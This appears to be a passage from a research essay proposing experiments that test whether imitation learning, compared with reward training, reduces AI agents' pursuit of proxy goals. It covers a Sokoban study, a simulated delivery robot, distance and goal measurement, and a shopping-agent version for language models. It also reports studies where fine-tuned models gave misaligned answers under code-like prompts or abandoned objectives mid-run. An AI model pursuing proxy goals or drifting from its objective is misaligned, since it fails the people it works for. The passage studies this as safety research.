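How much this matters for current systems depends on how much of their ability comes from imitation. Byrnes argued in July 2026 that language models are still powered mostly by imitative learning, not reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues' card game fits that view, as does work by Yue et al. (2025), which suggests that reward training may mainly make existing reasoning abilities more likely to appear. But even if nearly all of a model's abilities come from imitation, a short period of reward training could determine when it uses them. Gemma could already answer the science questions before the reward training, and 480 rewarded prompts were enough to stop it answering half of them.

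## Experiments that would confirm or refute the link

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained some agents by imitation and others by reward on the same tasks, then measured both how far each agent strays from the demonstrations and how often it pursues a proxy goal.

The closest experiment is by Lin and colleagues, who taught language models to play Sokoban, either from a program's moves or from rewards. The training prompts always named the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The researchers then changed the prompt to require a number for each direction. In a "fake" version of this test, the prompt required numbers but the game accepted only the old words, so a model could succeed only by ignoring that instruction.

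| Model and training | Old prompt | New prompt | Fake version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, imitating answers | 98% | 0% | 93% |
| Qwen, imitating answers with reasoning | 100% | 80% | 3% |
| Qwen, rewards | 90% | 69% | 0% |
| Llama, imitating answers | 92% | 0% | 90% |
| Llama, imitating answers with reasoning | 99% | 43% | 32% |
| Llama, rewards | 43% | 28% | 0% |

The fake version separates a wrong rule from a lack of skill, because a model that solves 93% of the puzzles in the old vocabulary can clearly play. But comparing reward training with imitation provides little evidence about the link. The reward-trained models also wrote out their reasoning, so the fair comparison is with models trained to imitate reasoning, and in that comparison the two Qwen models differ by only three points. The reward-trained Llama was much less competent than the models it was compared with. The Sokoban reward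 was given for choosing the expert's move, so it was close to imitation. Nobody measured distance from the demonstrations, and continuing to use the old vocabulary is more like a habit than a goal.

Success in the fake version fell to zero for both models when the demonstrations used many different names for the moves, which bears on the link. Penalties that kept a model near its starting point helped less with new prompts than this variety did.

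### A building with two traps

A better test could use a simulated delivery robot, with a simulation small enough for researchers to train hundreds of agents. Each level would have a random floor plan. The demonstrator would be a program that reads the parcel's label and takes a shortest route to the addressee, so its goal is known. The proxy goal would be to reach the nearest red door.

Environment shift is easy to create by sending parcels to the blue door, but policy-induced shift is harder. If every parcel is for the red door, a robot can take wrong turns all day without reaching a situation where the two goals call for different actions. The building therefore needs a second red door, with nobody behind it, in a back corridor that the program's routes never enter. A robot that strays into the corridor must choose between returning to the addressee and going through the nearer red door.

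The researchers can then vary three things separately:

- **Distinguishing situations in training.** Blue-door parcels make up between 0 and 10% of the training levels, much as in the mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues.
- **Policy-induced shift.** During testing, random moves replace up to 20% of the robot's own.
- **Environment shift.** Blue-door parcels make up between 0 and 100% of the test levels. In other test levels, only the wall colours change, which takes the robot away from its data without bringing the goals into conflict.

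The random moves simulate the robot's own errors. Suau and colleagues used similar methods, including a new starting cell and a diversion sign, to force agents onto other routes through the same maze. *Breaking Habits* calls what these tests measure "out-of-trajectory" generalization, to distinguish it from handling a changed environment.

Adding random moves to a single trained robot's behavior changes how far it drifts without changing its goal, but these artificial slips may not resemble natural ones. Researchers should therefore also compare robots that drift by different amounts because they learned from 100 or 10,000 demonstrations, although those robots may also have learned different goals.

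### Equal skill and equal data

Four types of agent learn the task: a behaviour cloner, a DAgger agent, a reward-trained agent with a KL penalty for moving away from the cloner, and a reward-trained agent without the penalty. All four use the same network architecture and receive the same observations, including the label.

When Brown and Young trained maze agents to reach one object and then another, the agents continued to value features of the first object after the second stage. A reward-trained agent that starts as a copy of the cloner could therefore keep the cloner's goal, so each type of reward training needs two versions, one starting from the cloner and one from random weights.

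The comparison should also account for each agent's skill. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded language-model agents on tasks where irrelevant cues in the prompt coincided with particular tools. The agents learned to call a tool because of its cue, but only in conditions where they could already use the tool reliably. Similarly, a robot that can't reach any door won't show a preference for red ones. The researchers should save each agent throughout training and compare agents with equal success, say 95% on red-door parcels. They should compare them again much later, since Suau and colleagues' PPO agents lost track of the correct goal only after they had settled on a route.

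Even if the reward-trained robot and the cloner are equally skilled, they have learned from different data. The reward-trained robot enters the back corridor many times during training, while the cloner never sees that corridor. If the reward-trained robot later ignores the red door in the empty room, the reason may be what it saw rather than how it learned. To check, the researchers can record every situation the reward-trained robot met, use the program to label the right move in each, and train another cloner on the result.

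These experiments also need many agents of each type. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which covers more than 1,000 agents, finds that changing only the random seed can change which object an agent prefers. Suppose half the agents of each type learn the proxy completely and the other half don't learn it at all. Estimating the difference between two types to within 20 percentage points, with 95% confidence, then takes about 50 agents of each type, and estimating it to within five points takes about 770. Running each agent more times would not reduce these numbers.

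### Predictions that could fail

If each run contains at most one distinguishing situation, the rate of proxy behaviour is a product:

share of runs that follow the proxy = share with a distinguishing situation × share of those in which the agent follows the proxy

The first factor affects how often a learned goal shows in behavior, and the second mostly reflects which goal the agent learned. Suppose a cloner meets a situation that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal in 0.5% of runs and follows the proxy in 90% of those, or 0.45% of all runs. A reward-trained robot meets such a situation in 20% of runs and follows the proxy in 2% of those, or 0.4% of all runs. The two look about equally safe in ordinary use, but the cloner has learned the wrong goal.

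If the link holds for expression, proxy behaviour in ordinary use should rise with distance from the demonstrations, and the training method should have no further effect once distance is held fixed. The first result alone would be weak evidence, because the building's layout almost guarantees that agents that stray further will enter the back corridor more often. The second prediction could more easily turn out false, but testing it requires setting in advance how small a difference counts as no effect, such as five percentage points. Otherwise, a small experiment could support the link merely by failing to detect a difference.

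Two results would refute the link. First, imitators that stay close to the demonstrations might follow the proxy as often as agents that stray. Second, close imitators might do better, but only until all the agents have equally varied data. Variety would then explain the benefit, and closeness would be a side effect.

To test formation, experimenters can give every agent only blue-door parcels or start it in the back corridor. All agents then face the same situations that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy, wherever they would normally go. If imitation helps agents learn the intended goal, cloners should follow the proxy less often than equally skilled reward-trained agents. Suau and colleagues' results suggest that cloners could instead follow it more often, because the program's routes never vary. Even if the test of expression supports the link, this test may not.

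### Measuring distance from the demonstrations

Because the program never acts at random, the total variation distance between its runs and the robot's in an unchanged building equals the share of the robot's runs that contain at least one move the program would not have made. If 8% of the robot's runs contain such a move, δ_pol is 8%. But this measure counts a run as completely different even if the robot only passes a desk on the other side, so the researchers also need to compare the situations that the program and the robot encounter.

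Comparing two policies' actions can't substitute for comparing the situations they visit. *Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) includes a proof that two policies can differ while visiting exactly the same situations, for example when the choice of action has no effect on what happens next.

Counting visits works in a small maze with plenty of runs, but otherwise it exaggerates the distance between two robots. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely situations and the robots behave identically. With a sample of 1,000 situations from each robot, the counts will typically be about 0.52 apart, although the true distance is zero. With camera images, hardly any two situations are identical, so counting gives a distance close to 1 for any pair of robots.

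A classifier avoids this problem. The researchers train it to tell the program's situations from the robot's and then test it on new ones:

total variation distance ≥ accuracy on the program's situations + accuracy on the robot's − 1

If the classifier correctly labels 60% of the program's situations and 70% of the robot's, the distance is at least 0.30. *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance* (2020) gives a correction for chance. With 1,000 independent test situations from each, the 95% lower limit is about 0.27. A classifier worse than the best possible one underestimates the distance, according to *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024), by twice the difference between their error rates. If this classifier errs 35% of the time and the best possible one would err 30% of the time, the true distance is 0.40.

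A classifier that fails to find a difference may just be a bad classifier, so the method can show that a robot has strayed but not that it has stayed close, which a defender of the link needs to show. In the simulator, the exact figure for whole runs solves this problem because the distance between the situations visited can't exceed it. This check isn't available for a real robot with a human courier. The classifier must also see the parcel labels.

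Some methods estimate the ratio between how often the robot visits each situation and how often the program does. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifiers usually estimate such ratios well when the KL divergence between the two distributions is below about 20 nats, but are often severely wrong when it is much larger. In a simple example, exponentially more data reduced the error only linearly. Researchers can split a large gap between distributions into smaller ones, for instance by comparing robots with 0%, 5% and 10% random moves in turn.

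If running the robot is too dangerous, researchers can estimate where it would go from recordings alone. *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness* (2026) describes a way to do this and notes that implementations may cap extreme ratios to keep the calculation stable. A cap is awkward for this experiment because the most extreme ratios belong to places that the program almost never visited.

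### Telling a goal from a habit

Brown and Young's procedure is a good starting point for measuring goals. For every pair of objects, they ran each agent 100 times in mazes containing both, and recorded how often it reached each object first and how often it reached neither within 200 steps. In the delivery building, reaching neither would count as lost competence, and reaching the red door first would count as possible pursuit of the proxy.

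A robot might also reach the red door by repeating turns from training. Moving the door or the starting point, as Langosco and colleagues did in their small grid, helps to rule this out. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also changed grids in ways that kept the difficulty the same, by reflecting them, rotating them, and swapping the start with the goal. They found no significant change in how well a language model navigated.

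However, the same model sometimes took detours towards objects it didn't need. In a maze with a key but no door to unlock, it reached the goal in 98.9% of runs but picked up the key in 17%, and 75% of its wasted moves led towards the key. The researchers should therefore count detours past the red door separately from deliveries there.

*GRAIL* (2026) scores whole runs by training one imitator for each candidate goal and picking the goal whose imitator best explains a new run. The researchers could train one imitator on trips to addressees and another on trips to red doors. They should also add a third that repeats fixed sequences of turns. Otherwise, the method will label habits as goals, because it always picks something from its list.

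Internal probes, which are small classifiers trained on a network's activations, can help explain mistakes. Arghal and colleagues used one to reconstruct the grid as the model represented it. The probe identified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with 39% for a simpler linear probe. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid would have been right in the reconstructed one. Many of the errors therefore seemed to come from pursuing the right goal with a wrong map, as when a robot takes a parcel to the red door because it has misread where the addressee sits.

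But probes have the same weakness as the training data. If every parcel in the probe's training set goes to the red door, a probe for "destination" can't distinguish the door from the addressee, so the set has to include levels where the two differ. Even then, finding a destination in the activations doesn't show that the robot uses it. When Arghal and colleagues edited the activations, the model's choice of action changed only if they edited every layer at once. The evidence would be much stronger if editing the destination sent the robot somewhere else.

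### No failures in 1,000 runs

Suppose a robot makes 1,000 independent deliveries without a mistake. If its true failure rate is r, the probability of this record is (1 − r)^1000. Setting that equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record:

r ≈ −ln(0.05) / 1,000 ≈ 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

The 95% upper limit on the failure rate after n runs without a failure is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. After 1,000 such runs, the limit is about 0.3%, which would still allow 3,000 misdeliveries in a million runs. In medicine, where researchers use the rule for side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises asking how thorough the detection methods were. If experimenters notice only half of all misdeliveries, the limit doubles to about 0.6%.

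Staging situations that distinguish a proxy goal from the intended one is far more efficient than looking for them in ordinary runs, because so few of those runs may contain one. If the robot delivers 1,000 staged blue-door parcels correctly, its failure rate on such parcels is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If such parcels make up at most 2% of its work, they cause failures in at most 0.006% of all deliveries. Showing this directly would take 50,000 ordinary runs without a failure. The staged result covers only the proxy that the researchers thought of, and only blue-door parcels like the ones they staged.

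It also covers only one trained robot. To show that a training method produces red-door robots less than 0.3% of the time, the researchers would have to train 1,000 robots and find no red-door robots.

### A version for language models

The demonstrator could be a program that shops online. It is instructed to buy the cheapest laptop that meets a specification, so it opens each offer and compares prices. In nearly all the training tasks, the cheapest suitable laptop is also the first suitable one on the list, so "buy the first suitable one" is a proxy goal. The researchers turn the program's searches and purchases into text and train the same four types of agent on it. The DAgger version is easy to run because the program can supply the right action in any situation a model reaches. Distance should be based on the actions rather than the wording, so that a harmless paraphrase doesn't count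 as drift.

The researchers can vary policy-induced shift without retraining by starting a run with another agent's actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that recent models in a simulated stock market mostly kept to their objective under pressure, but often abandoned it when they had to continue a weaker agent's run. Only GPT-5.1 consistently resisted this drift. A clumsy opening could also cue a model to imitate a careless shopper, so some openings should be clumsy but clearly aimed at finding the lowest price.

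The tests should include prompts both like and unlike the training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned. When the prompt asked for answers in the form of a Python string, which resembles the code in the training data, 22.3% were. A test that used only prompts unlike the training data would have missed this. They also found that models trained with inoculation prompts could look safe on standard questions and then misbehave when a prompt resembled the inoculation, even if the new prompt had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own outputs reduced this problem but did not remove it.

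The choice of starting model could also distort the comparison. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes models that became broadly misaligned after training on wrong answers, by imitation or by reward. The misalignment was stronger in models without earlier safety training under reward training, but not under imitation. Researchers who test only one starting model could mistake this difference for an effect of distance.

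Every pretrained model has also learned from millions of people whose goals nobody recorded, so experimenters know the demonstrator's goal only for the fine-tuning stage. Training a small network from scratch on the program's text would avoid this problem, but that network would be much less like a modern language model.

Language models make rare failures easier to study. If a shopping agent chooses a purchase without reasoning first, researchers can compute the probability of a wrong purchase for each prompt instead of waiting for one to happen. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) uses the highest of these probabilities in a test set to forecast how risk grows with the number of queries. The forecast assumes that the test prompts represent those in real use, so it can fail under environment shift. One suggested remedy is to keep updating the forecast with prompts from real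 use.
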